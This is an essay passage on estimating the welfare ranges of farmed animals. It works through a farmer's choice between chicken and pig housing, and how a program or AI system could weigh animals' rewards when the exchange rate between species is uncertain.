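Scientists have no agreed measure of how intense an animal's feelings are, so the researchers started from theories about what feelings do. Feelings might indicate how good or bad something is, provide a common currency for comparing options, or help an animal learn. Under all three theories, feeling may be linked to the complexity of an animal's concepts, decisions and emotions. The researchers therefore reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits that might indicate such complexity, including parental care and reversal learning, which means dropping a habit that is no longer rewarded and switching to a new one.

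For each species and trait, reviewers chose between "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no", "likely no" and "unknown". Applying the same standard to every species was hard. *The Welfare Range Table* reports that honey bees at first got a "lean yes" for transitive inference, the ability to work out that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C, while pigs got a "lean no". Scientists had held pigs to a stricter standard, so the reviewers changed the pigs' entry to "lean yes". Other reviewers then checked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a few entries from "unknown" to "lean yes" but never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes. This is good evidence that the table reflects the literature, but not that the traits have much to do with how strongly animals feel.

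Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how a computer simulation turns these judgements into ranges. Each judgement stands for a span of probabilities, such as 0.5 to 0.75 for "lean yes". The program picks a probability from that span and uses it to decide at random whether the animal has the trait. It treats traits judged "unknown" as absent. It then adds up the animal's traits, giving five times the weight to those the researchers are confident matter, applies a formula to the sum, and divides the result by the human score. The researchers assume that humans have every trait. The program repeats this process 10,000 times for each species.

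Models use different formulas, and the choice of formula can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model uses ten traits, two of which count five times as much as the others. A human, with all ten, scores 18. An animal with one of the two important traits and six of the others scores 11. If the model uses these sums directly, the animal's range is 11/18, or 0.61, of a human's. If it cubes them first, the animal's range is 0.23 of a human's. Another model divides the score for traits linked to pleasure and pain by the score for traits linked to thinking, so an animal with a high first score and a low second score can have a larger range than a human.

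Next, the program adjusts for how fast an animal may experience time. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, and they may have more moments of experience in each second. The researchers put the chance that this matters for welfare at 28%. For an animal that can see flicker at 1.5 times the human limit, a 28% chance of multiplying the range by 1.5 raises the range by 14% on average.

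The last adjustment is for *sentience*, the capacity to feel anything. The program multiplies each range by the probability that the species is sentient, so the 0.52 for pigs and 0.33 for chickens already include this discount. The probabilities start from judgements that three researchers made in 2019. They rise if the animal shows more of the relevant behaviours than people can perform unconsciously, and fall if it shows fewer. To keep the changes small, Duffy raises the ratio of the two scores to the power of a quarter, so an animal with twice the score would gain only about 19%. She describes the exponent as somewhat arbitrary and invites others to try different ones.

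The 2019 judgements did not cover carp or salmon, and the researchers gave both fish the starting probability for crabs. Salmon ended up with a median probability of sentience of 0.33, compared with 0.42 for bees. One reader of the 2023 estimates guessed that using the crab figure for salmon was the main reason bees scored higher.

### The estimates

The program combines eight models and gives each an equal chance of being right. For the published figures, the researchers added a ninth model, in which an animal's range is its neuron count divided by a human's. The table gives the results for eight of the eleven species. A value of 1 equals the human range. Under the combined model, the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the low and high figures.

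| Species | Median | Low to high (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The low figures for pigs and chickens come from the neuron model. It has one ninth of the weight (about 11%), so its tiny values fill the bottom 5% of the distribution. Without it, the low figures rise to 0.199 for pigs and 0.086 for chickens, while the medians rise only to 0.565 and 0.368.

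Duffy points out that even these wide intervals cover doubts about traits and models but not about the whole method. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates "placeholders", although it considers them the best available, and says that nobody should be very confident in any such number. It is more confident in some looser claims. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gives a probability of 0.7 that no farmed vertebrate on its list has a range more than twice as large as another's, and 0.65 that their ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range.

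Comparing the ends of the chicken's and pig's intervals overstates the uncertainty in the ratio between them. Dividing the chicken's low figure by the pig's high one gives 0.002, and dividing the chicken's high figure by the pig's low one gives about 170. But a model that gives one animal a small welfare range usually gives the other a small one too. Under the neuron model, both ranges are below 1% of a human's, yet the chicken's is still almost half the pig's. A model that is badly wrong about how animals compare with people may therefore be close to right about how a chicken compares with a pig.

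### What the book changed

*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024) presents a later version of the estimates, which reduces the number of models to three. A model that adds up traits has 60% of the weight, one based on the nervous system has 30%, and the *equality model*, in which every species has the same range as humans, has 10%. The researchers had left the equality model out in 2023 because critics could accuse them of biasing the estimates in favour of animals.

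| Species | Mean in 2023 | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The chicken's range rises from about two thirds of the pig's to about nine tenths. This matters more to the farmer than any change relative to humans, but it doesn't come from a discovery about chickens or pigs. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is the same, and that he stands by the broad result that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. The book's website, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, calls the results "tentative, proof-of-concept". Rethink Priorities still showed the 2023 figures on its website in August 2026.

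### Counting neurons

Counting neurons is simpler than reviewing 90 traits. Duffy puts a pig's neuron count at 0.00535 of a human's and a chicken's at 0.00244. If welfare ranges were proportional to these counts, it would take about 190 pigs or 410 chickens to match one person's range. A chicken's range would be 0.46 of a pig's.

In *Quantifying Animal Well-being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons* (2020), the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears rate how well an animal is doing on a scale for its own species, then multiply that rating by the species' capacity for well-being. The number of neurons can serve as a guide to capacity. The Moral Weight Project similarly multiplies a position within a range by the size of the range. The main difference is that Budolfson and Spears replace the project's long list of traits with one formula and a few known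 inputs, so anyone can see what drives the result.

To use a formula based on neurons, we still have to decide how much each extra neuron adds. If capacity grows with the square root of the number of neurons, the chicken's range is 0.68 of the pig's instead of 0.46. We also have to decide which neurons to count. Elephants have about three times as many as humans, but nearly all of the extra ones are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Counting only the neurons involved in feeling would make more sense, but scientists don't know exactly which those are, and the relevant regions in a chicken's brain are organised differently from a pig's.

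There is also little reason to think that more neurons make a feeling stronger. They might let an animal distinguish more kinds of pain, or remember pain for longer, without making the pain worse. For reasons like these, Rethink Priorities decided not to rely on neuron counts alone. It describes the weight it does give them as a compromise with people who trust them more. It adds that some ways of using neuron counts would raise the estimates for invertebrates.

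### Does having more traits mean feeling more?

Counting traits faces a similar objection. An animal that can use tools, recognise itself and plan ahead may have more varied feelings than one that can't, but its worst pain needn't be any stronger. Rethink Priorities says that humans seem to differ from other animals more in the variety of their feelings than in their intensity, and that under hedonism variety probably doesn't matter. If so, it is hard to see why many of the traits belong on the list.

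The researchers reply that every trait on the list is relevant under some version of hedonism or some theory of feeling. They couldn't settle which theory was right, so they included traits from all of them. They could drop the traits that don't work if there were an independent way to check the results, but they admit there isn't one. This is a fair reason not to pick traits by hand, but it doesn't show that the total is proportional to intensity. If every feeling a chicken had were ten times as strong as we think, she could have the same traits, and the simulation would give her the same range.

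Like food and effort, the traits therefore give an exchange rate only if we add an assumption, in this case that a given share of the human traits goes with the same share of human intensity in every species. They have some advantages over food and effort. A chicken's traits don't change when she is hungry, and a pig doesn't score higher just because it is strong enough to push a heavy door. If feelings evolved to support learning and decisions, there is at least some reason to think that animals that learn and decide in more complex ways have a wider range of intensity, though we can't tell from the theories how much wider.

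Recording each trait as present or absent also hides large differences. Parental care counts the same for a hen as for a human, although humans look after their children for many years. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of reversal learning, which might turn out to have ten levels, with shrimp reaching only the second. But researchers have not measured most of the traits in a way that allows grading, and inventing the grades could build in a bias towards humans.

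### What we don't know about the animals

Rethink Priorities found many unknowns in its review and very little evidence that any animal lacks a trait. The gaps are largest for traits that concern emotion, which matter most under hedonism. This creates two errors in opposite directions.

Because the simulation counts unknown traits as absent, it gives low scores to species that few people have studied. The researchers suspect this explains most of the gap separating fish from pigs and chickens. They also find it implausible that bees score higher than salmon, but they left the result as it was because the two intervals overlap so much and they knew of no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary.

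The opposite error arises if scientists rarely publish what animals can't do. The table would then have too few negative entries, and the ranges would be too high. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and thinks it might justify lowering its estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. If the discount is the same for chickens and pigs, the farmer can ignore it. If scientists have looked harder for clever behaviour in pigs than in chickens, correcting for this would make the two ranges more alike.

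Some people reject the estimates because the results seem absurd. Nuño Sempere, who commented on the 2023 post, combined the estimates with his own prior view of how animals compare with people, which moved them towards that view. Fischer answered that Sempere's prior reflected how much he cared about chickens, not how intensely they could feel. He also thinks that our intuitions about animals are biased and that nobody has checked their accuracy. Bias is a reasonable concern, since most of us eat some of the animals we are judging. But the project also relies on intuition, because people chose the traits, decided which ones should count five times, and set the probabilities of sentience from which the simulation starts.

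### Which models, and what counts as welfare?

The choice of models also adds doubt. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* notes that pigs and chickens ranked near the top in all of the models, fish and octopuses in the middle and insects at the bottom, and takes this as a sign that the results don't depend on one method. The agreement does show that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact formula, but the models draw on the same table of traits, so any mistake in it would affect them all. The farmer also needs to know how much larger the pig's range is, which a ranking doesn't show.

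Models that rank species in the same order can still disagree about the ratio between their welfare ranges. Suppose a chicken has 80% of a pig's score for traits. A model that uses the scores directly gives a ratio of 0.8, while one that cubes them gives 0.51. No experiment shows whether to cube the scores. The researchers deal with this by spreading their confidence over several models, but the weights are conventions, whether equal for eight models or 60, 30 and 10% for three. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* calls the project very valuable but argues that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, are far too confident in its numbers.

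Other critics reject hedonism. One reader of the 2023 post valued freedom, achievement and love as well as happiness, and doubted that most animals could have these other goods. Counting them would increase the human welfare range, making animals' ranges smaller by comparison. Rethink Priorities argues that this would lower its estimates by about two thirds at most, because pleasure and pain are an important part of welfare on most theories. Fischer added in the discussion that many campaigns for better treatment of farmed animals would still look cost-effective even if such goods made the human range a hundred times larger.

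This dispute matters less when we compare two animals, because cutting both ranges by two thirds leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But the farmer's answer could change if pigs had valuable things in their lives that chickens lacked, such as friendships, and these widened the pig's range. With the 2023 medians, an increase of about a fifth would be enough.

### The farmer's choice in welfare ranges

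Suppose that the four kinds of housing cover each animal's whole welfare range, from worst to best, and that its rewards are proportional to its welfare. Losing the outdoor run then costs the chicken 0.75 of her range, and leaving the stall gains the pig 0.40 of its range. We multiply each by the animal's 2023 median:

chicken's loss = 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25

pig's gain = 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.21

Both results are in units of a human's welfare range. The chicken would lose slightly more than the pig would gain, so the farmer should leave the money with her. The exchange rate w is 2.5 under the zero-one rule, and multiplying it by the ratio of the two ranges, 0.64, gives 1.6, which is still above the threshold of 4/3.

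The two sides are equal when the chicken's range is 0.53 times the pig's (0.40/0.75). Below that ratio, the farmer should move the money. The human range cancels when we divide one animal's range by the other's.

| Source of the ranges | Chicken's range ÷ pig's range | Exchange rate w | Should the farmer move the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron counts (Duffy) | 0.46 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Medians from 2023 | 0.64 | 1.6 | No |
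| Means from 2023 | 0.67 | 1.7 | No |
| Means in the book | 0.91 | 2.3 | No |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 2.5 | No |

Only the neuron counts support moving the money, and only if the welfare range is nearly proportional to the number of neurons. If the range grows with the number of neurons raised to some power, that power must be at least about 0.8. Rethink Priorities' looser claim, that no farmed vertebrate's range is more than twice another's, also favours the chicken. It puts her range between half and twice the pig's, and the farmer should move the money only if her range is less than about 0.53 times the pig's.

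The discount for sentience lowers the chicken's estimate proportionally more than the pig's, because the chicken's median probability of being sentient is 0.90 and the pig's is 0.97. Dividing the 2023 means by the mean probabilities of sentience removes the discount and raises the ratio of the chicken's range to the pig's from 0.67 to about 0.71. A farmer who is sure that both animals can feel should therefore give the chicken slightly more weight than the discounted ratio implies.

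### Do the tests reach the ends of the range?

The calculation treats a bare cage as the worst that can happen to a chicken and an outdoor run as the best. Rethink Priorities defines the top of the human welfare range by the average welfare of a healthy individual. If we define the top for animals the same way, the run may be fairly close to the top of a chicken's range. But a hen that other hens are pecking to death is surely worse off than a healthy one in a bare cage. The stall may not be near the bottom of the pig's range either.

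Let f be the share of an animal's welfare range that the four kinds of housing cover. The exchange rate is then:

w = 2.5 × (chicken's range × f_chicken) / (pig's range × f_pig)

Suppose the housing covers half of the chicken's range and 70% of the pig's. With the 2023 medians, the chicken's loss becomes 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.12, and the pig's gain becomes 0.40 × 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.15. The farmer should now move the money, as he should whenever f_chicken is less than about 83% of f_pig. So even if we knew both welfare ranges exactly, we could get the answer wrong by misjudging how bad a stall is compared with the worst things that can happen to a pig.

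Choices between gambles could in principle reveal f. A researcher would let the chicken choose between the certainty of a bare cage and a gamble that leads either to the outdoor run or to something close to the worst experience she could have. But teaching the chicken what the gamble involved would mean inflicting that experience on her, and no ethics committee should allow that. The experiments with mazes, doors and levers stay far from such extremes.

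Researchers could instead judge how severe a condition is by its effects on the animal. The Welfare Footprint Project grades pain by how much it disrupts an animal's life, and pain of the worst grade takes up nearly all of the animal's attention. If we treated that grade as the bottom of every animal's range, we could estimate how far above it life in a stall lies. The estimate would rest on the judgment of people who know the animals well, though, rather than on the animals' choices. It would also assume that pain of the worst grade is as close to the bottom of a chicken's range as it is to the bottom of a pig's.

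Fischer, in *Beyond ordinal scales*, points out that standard methods for assessing welfare only rank conditions and don't measure how much worse one is than another. Inferred rewards could help. In the hen example, "halfway to her worst state" was an assumption, but an experiment can show that a hen cares twice as much about the step from a perch to litter as about the step from a bare cage to a perch. Behaviour then gives the relative sizes of the steps between tested conditions, and the moral-weight estimate gives the size of the range, but someone still has to supply f.

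### Are rewards proportional to welfare?

Even if the housing covered each animal's full range, the proportions could be wrong. If the chicken avoids risk, as in the example for Sen's objection to Harsanyi, losing the run lowers her welfare by 15/16 of her range instead of three quarters. With the 2023 median, that loss is 0.31 in human units, which strengthens the case for leaving the money with her.

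The error could also favour the chicken. If she is drawn to risk, and chooses as if to maximise the expected square of her welfare, her rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 4 correspond to welfare levels of 0, 1, 1.73 and 2. Losing the run then lowers her welfare by half of its range, or about 0.17. If the pig's rewards are proportional to its welfare, its gain of 0.21 is now larger than her loss, and the farmer should move the money.

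Hedonism further weakens the link between rewards and welfare. The project estimates the range of an animal's feelings, while rewards inferred from choices measure what it wants. The rats that had lost their dopamine would starve next to food they still seemed to like. If we multiplied their inferred rewards by a rat's welfare range, we would conclude that food hardly mattered to them. The mismatch is probably much smaller for healthy chickens and pigs. Researchers could check this by comparing the inferred rewards with signs of how an animal feels once in the housing, such as its calls or how readily it plays.

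### Where neutral lies within the range

A welfare range is the distance between an animal's best and worst states, and it doesn't specify where neutral lies between them. A range of 10 could run from −5 to 5 or from −9 to 1. The position of neutral makes no difference to the farmer's budget question.

The neutral point does affect comparisons in DALYs, since a DALY is the distance from neutral to the top of the human range. If humans run from −50 to 50 and hens from −9 to 1, moving a hen from half her worst level (−4.5) to a quarter of it (−2.25) gains 2.25 units instead of 1.25. The reform then averts 0.045 DALYs per hen per year instead of 0.025, although the hen's range is still 10% of a human's.

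The position of the neutral point matters even more when one animal replaces another. A reader of the 2023 post imagined two animals, each in its worst possible state, one with twice the welfare range of the other. If neutral is in the middle of both ranges, using the animal with the smaller range instead of the other reduces suffering. But if the larger range runs from −0.2 to 1.8 and the smaller one from −0.9 to 0.1, the replacement lowers welfare by 0.7, from −0.2 to −0.9. Fischer replied that people in animal research often prefer to experiment on "simpler" animals such as fruit flies, a preference this kind of reasoning is meant to support. He agreed that locating the neutral point was important and very hard, and said his team was looking at several kinds of evidence for it.

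The same difficulty affects the farmer who can keep either one pig in the bare group pen or three chickens in cages with perches. The pig is 0.40 of the way up its welfare range, and each chicken is 0.25 of the way up its own. If neutral is at the bottom of both ranges, the 2023 medians give the pig 0.21 and the three chickens a total of 0.25, so a farmer who wants the larger total should keep the chickens. If neutral is in the middle, the pig's welfare is −0.05 and the chickens' total is −0.25. The same farmer should then keep the pig rather than the chickens, but keeping neither would be better still because all four lives would be below neutral.

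## How can a system decide when the exchange rate is uncertain?

Suppose the farmer lets a computer program spend the budget on housing for both animals. The program needs a rule for combining the chicken's rewards with the pig's, and its designer must write it without knowing w. Moral-weight estimates don't resolve this uncertainty, because some place w above the threshold of 4/3 and others place it below.

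### Adding rewards inside a program

Engineers meet a simpler version of this problem when they train an AI system on several rewards at once. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems without giving them the correct answers. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and each solution earned two rewards. The first, a number between 0 and 1, was the share of the seven solutions that reached the same answer. The second measured how strongly the model's predictions favoured particular words, and its size depends on how many words the model can choose from.

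When the researchers combined the raw rewards, the second had roughly ten times as much influence on training as the first, and the models became less accurate. The second reward had more influence because its values were larger, not because it was ten times as important. The researchers fixed this by rescaling each reward separately within every group of seven solutions, as in the equal-variance rule.

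They then added the two rescaled rewards with a weight of 0.5 each. The researchers chose those weights, which don't follow from the rescaling, but they could test the result on problems with known answers. Late in training, models that learned from only one of the rewards scored 0% on a set of school maths problems, while a small model trained on both, with an extra safeguard, kept about 89% of its best accuracy. The farmer can't run such a test, because there is no answer key for weighing a chicken's interests against a pig's.

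When two animals disagree about two options, rescaling within each decision always produces a tie, as the narrow zero-one rule does. For example, the chicken's rewards of 4 and 1 become +1 and −1, and the pig's rewards of 0 and 4 become −1 and +1, so both options total 0.

### Pooled choices

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People pick the better of two responses, and the developers fit a single reward function to everyone's choices. A designer could do the same with animals by pooling all the choices made in a barn. The designer never specifies an exchange rate, but the fitted reward function still favours some individuals over others.

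Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that a reward fitted to pooled choices can favour the option that is worse on average, with an example that also works for a barn. Suppose 70 hens like a warmer setting by 1 unit and 30 hens dislike it by 3 units. The warmer setting is worse on average, at 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. In a softmax model, the 70 hens choose it 73% of the time and the other 30 about 5% of the time. The pooled figure is about 53%, so the fitted reward favours the warmer setting. If the 30 hens disliked it by 100 units, the average would fall to −29.3, but the pooled figure would still be about 51%, because hens that already avoid the warmer setting almost every time can't show a stronger dislike through their choices.

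Aouad and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about which pairs people compare, the usual method weights each individual by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first option. This gives the least weight to the individuals with the firmest preferences. For a single pair, someone who picks one option 73% of the time would get a weight of 0.20, and someone who picks it 95% of the time would get 0.05.

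Their alternative, the sign estimator, looks for the reward function that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible, regardless of how large each majority is. This gives the same ranking as average utility if individual differences are symmetrical, so that for every individual who likes an option more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry, and it cut disagreement with the group's average preferences from 12% to 8%. However, the sign estimator would still choose the warmer setting for the 100 hens, because 53% of them prefer it and the hens' preferences aren't symmetrical. A barn with many chickens and a few pigs could easily have the same problem. The model also assumes that everyone's choices have equally large random errors, so its "average utility" is measured in units of choice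 noise.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a review by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), identifies the voting rule implicit in the usual method. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted reward ranks options by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random individual prefers the option to a random alternative. Suppose three hens and two pigs share a barn with three possible layouts, A, B and C. From best to worst, the hens rank the layouts A, B, C and the pigs rank them B, C, A.

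| Layout | Borda score with all three layouts | Borda score with only A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | not included |

B wins when C is on the list and A wins when it isn't, even though all five animals prefer B to C. If the designer replaces each set of choices with the majority's choice, as many developers do, A wins even with C on the list, because A beats each of the others by three votes to two. The designer's method can therefore determine whether the hens or the pigs get the layout they prefer. Halpern and colleagues object that describing all this as statistical estimation makes an ethical choice look like a technical detail.

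### Averaging over possible exchange rates

A designer could openly list the possible exchange rates, give each a probability and take the average. Suppose a chicken's welfare range has a 50% chance of being a tenth of a pig's and a 50% chance of being equal to it, and the four kinds of housing cover each animal's whole range. Moving the money lowers the chicken's welfare by 0.75 of its range and raises the pig's welfare by 0.40 of its range. We can measure both changes using either the pig's range or the chicken's range as the unit.

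| Chicken's range ÷ pig's range | Loss and gain in pig ranges | Net | Loss and gain in chicken ranges | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 and 0.40 | +0.325 | 0.75 and 4.0 | +3.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 and 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.75 and 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Average | 0.41 and 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.75 and 2.2 | +1.45 |

Measured in pig ranges, the expected loss is slightly larger than the expected gain, so the program should leave the money with the chicken. Measured in chicken ranges, the expected gain is almost three times the expected loss, so it should move the money. Within each of the two cases, the better action is the same in both units. But switching from pig ranges to chicken ranges multiplies the first row by ten and leaves the second unchanged, which affects the decision as much as making the first case ten times as likely relative to the second.

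Brian Tomasik describes this problem on his website, Reducing Suffering, with two elephants and a human who are about to suffer the same pain. We can spare either the human or both elephants. An elephant counts either as much as a human or a quarter as much, with equal probability. Measured in humans, sparing the elephants is worth 2 or ½, which averages 1.25, so we should spare the elephants. Measured in pairs of elephants, sparing the human is worth ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so we should spare the human.

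Tomasik compares this to the *two-envelopes problem*. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you hold one of them. The other seems equally likely to contain half or double your amount, an average of 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, describes a common diagnosis. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping gains or loses $10, so there is no reason to swap. The argument goes wrong by using "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, because that amount is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

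With money, we can solve the problem by counting in dollars. Tomasik thinks we can do something similar when we are uncertain only about facts. For example, if we cared about how many neurons fire each second in particular parts of the brain, we could use that number as our unit. But he thinks there is no solution when we are uncertain about values, such as whether a bigger brain deserves more weight. Each view then has its own utility function, and multiplying one function by 1,000 changes the average without changing what that view recommends. He regards this as the same problem as comparing utilities between individuals. We therefore still need a common unit even if we put probabilities on w.

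### Using human experience as the unit

Shiller replies on behalf of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which sets the human welfare range at 1 in every model, so that only the animals' ranges are uncertain. He argues that we know how bad a pricked finger feels without knowing anything about neurons or other species. Learning how a chicken's suffering compares with a human's wouldn't make your migraine any better or worse. Since the project assumes hedonism, its models differ only on which traits indicate pleasure and pain. On this view the uncertainty is factual, so we can average the models' estimates in human units.

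This gives the farmer a single answer, but probabilities for the ratio of a chicken's range to a pig's aren't enough to work it out. Suppose we are sure that a pig's range is 0.5 of a human's, and think a chicken's is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. The chicken's expected loss is 0.75 × 0.275 = 0.21 and the pig's gain is 0.20, so the money should stay. Now suppose we are sure that a chicken's range is 0.05, and think a pig's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. The chicken's loss is 0.04 and the pig's expected gain is 0.11, so the money should move. In both cases the ratio is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. Shiller calls this the "ratio incorporation problem". To solve it, we have to say which animal's range we are unsure of relative to a human's.

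The project's simulation estimates each species relative to humans. An expected total depends on averages, so the program should use the 2023 means instead of the medians. With those means, leaving the money with the chicken gives the higher expected total.

Shiller admits that it is "somewhat mysterious" how we could know how great our own capacity for suffering is. People may be unsure even how their own experiences compare. Someone who thinks their worst migraine was either twice or half as bad as their worst toothache can run into the two-envelopes problem without considering any other animal. A deeper objection is that there may be no fact about how strongly a shrimp feels, only a decision about how to classify its states. Shiller accepts that this would undermine the idea of a welfare range. His reply works best for someone who already agrees with Harsanyi that these comparisons are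 factual, and it gives someone who denies this, as Robbins did, little reason to reconsider.

### Giving each view a say

If the uncertainty is about values, we can treat each view like a voter. One way to do this is to apply the zero-one rule to the views instead of to the animals. If a chicken's range is a tenth of a pig's, the gap between the worst and best housing for the two animals together is 1.1 pig ranges, so moving the money gains 0.325/1.1, or about 0.30 of that gap. If the ranges are equal, the gap is 2 pig ranges, and moving the money loses 0.35/2, or about 0.18 of it. If the two views are equally probable, the program should move the money. For the elephants and the human, this method gives a tie. Tomasik doesn't support using it generally, partly because it can favour selfishness. Someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals can probably raise their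 own welfare by a given share more easily than they can raise the welfare of every animal on Earth by the same share.

He prefers a *moral parliament*, in which each view is a faction that can bargain with the others and spend part of the budget. This works well for a charity, which can fund some projects for hens and some for pigs. The farmer has only one decision to make, and half the money might not be enough for either the outdoor run or the group pen. Across many farms, the factions could trade, each giving way where it has less at stake. The designer would still have to decide how much power each faction gets and what happens if the factions can't agree.

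Szabo and colleagues discuss several alternatives to the average. *Maximin* chooses the option whose worst score is highest, a *trimmed mean* leaves out the most extreme scores before averaging, and the *highest median* chooses the option with the best middle score after weighting each view by its credence. They prove that the highest median prevents a view with low credence from dominating just because its numbers are huge. If the program gives 60% credence to equal ranges and scores leaving the money as 0, the median score for moving it is −0.35 in both pig ranges and chicken ranges, so the program leaves the money where it is. With two options, one of them scored as 0, the units don't matter because changing them never turns a gain into a loss. But the program would also leave the money if the pig had a thousand times as much to gain on the other view. Szabo and colleagues assume a common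 scale throughout, so they don't offer their methods as a substitute for one.

### Acting only when every plausible rate agrees

In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed a way to use what we know about an exchange rate without choosing a single value. He called it *partial comparability*. We start with a set of admissible weights, which are those we can't rule out, and count one option as at least as good as another only if it comes out that way under all of them:

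(weight of chicken × change for chicken) + (weight of pig × change for pig) ≥ 0, for every admissible pair of weights

Suppose the chicken's range could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 times the pig's, and call this ratio r. Moving the money changes total welfare by 0.40 − 0.75r pig ranges. This is +0.325 when r is 0.1 and −0.35 when r is 1, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. Suppose the farmer then finds a cheaper way to build the group pen, and the chicken only has to move from the outdoor run to the barn floor with litter. She loses a quarter of her range, and the total changes by 0.40 − 0.25r. This is +0.375 when r is 0.1 and +0.15 when r is 1, so the change improves total welfare at every admissible rate.

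We only need to check the lowest and highest possible values of r, because the total changes steadily with r. This takes no probabilities, so the two-envelopes problem doesn't arise. Measuring in chicken ranges divides the total by r, which is always positive, so a gain is still a gain. The rule would rank every pair of options if we knew r exactly, but would approve only changes that leave neither animal worse off if we couldn't rule out any value of r. Ruling out more values can settle more decisions and never reverses an earlier one.

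When a decision affects many animals, a system can sometimes make it even if the exchange rate is very uncertain. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a newsletter post from an animal advocacy organisation, reports one colleague's estimate that a human's welfare range is between 1 and about 100,000 times a chicken's, after allowing for doubts about whether chickens can feel. Suppose a reform costs one person 1% of their welfare range and benefits each hen by 25% of hers. If it helps more than 4,000 hens, it is an improvement at every exchange rate in that interval, and many farms keep more hens than that.

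The rule doesn't determine what to do with unranked options, and a program that treats them all as permitted can make things worse. Suppose it makes the original move, so the chicken has the cage with a perch and the pig has the group pen. A second change would give the chicken the barn floor and put the pig back in the stall. The chicken would gain half of her range and the pig would lose 0.40 of its range, so this change is also unranked. If the program makes it too, the pig is back where it started and the chicken has lost her outdoor run, which is worse than the starting point at every exchange rate.

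Refusing all unranked changes has the opposite problem, because it can block improvements. Suppose another farm could move a chicken from a bare cage to an outdoor run by moving a pig from straw to a bare group pen. The chicken would gain its whole range and the pig would lose 0.20 of its range, so this change is unranked too. But if both farms make their changes, the chickens gain 0.25 in total and the pigs gain 0.20. If the two chickens have equal ranges, and so do the two pigs, the combined plan is an improvement at any exchange rate. A program should therefore compare whole plans with the starting point instead of judging each step separately. It could refer any unranked plans to the farmer, who would at least know that the answer depends on r.

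The decision depends on which exchange rates the designer allows. If the designer raised the lower limit on r from 0.1 to 0.6, the program would always leave the money with the chicken, since the break-even value is 0.53. The designer has to justify the limits, just as they would a single value, but a range of 0.1 to 1 is easier to defend than a value of 0.64.

### Protected minimums

A designer can also limit how the program may treat each animal, for example by requiring that every hen has at least a perch and a nest box and that no pig lives in a single stall. Welfare scientists can set these minimums for one species at a time, using signs of injury, fear or frustration, without comparing chickens with pigs. On our farm, this rule would require the program to move the money, since the chicken would still have a perch and the pig would get out of the stall.

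The rule doesn't count a hen's losses as long as she stays above her minimum. It would give the same answer if 10,000 hens had to lose their outdoor runs to get one pig out of a stall. It also fails when the budget can't meet every minimum. If hens must have litter, the farmer can meet the hen's minimum or the pig's, but not both. The program then needs an order of priority, which requires comparing the two species again. The minimums can also favour one species, because a stricter standard for pigs directs more of the budget to them.

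Ziesche suggests something similar on a larger scale in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*. People with very different values have largely agreed on universal human rights, so designers might build AI systems that respect both human and animal rights. If a right only forbids certain actions, such as confining an animal, a system can respect it without measuring anyone's welfare. But Ziesche thinks this would mostly preserve the present situation, and would like AI systems to do more, for example by reducing the suffering that predators cause. To help prey at the expense of predators, a system needs a way to weigh one animal's interests against another's, which a list of forbidden actions doesn't provide.

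### Proposals for AI systems that serve animals

Ziesche offers no rule for combining values but warns that an AI system told to end animal suffering might painlessly kill every animal. Ziesche would prevent this by giving enough weight to self-preservation. That weight must exceed the weight of the suffering that killing would prevent, so the designer needs some idea of where zero lies on an animal's reward scale as well as how large the scale's units are.

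Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI system should do what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Moret would extend it to all beings with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The system would build a detailed model of each mind, work out what that mind would want if it knew more and reasoned better, and follow the wishes that the improved models shared. Moret argues for including animals but gives no rule for weighing a chicken's wishes against a pig's when they conflict.

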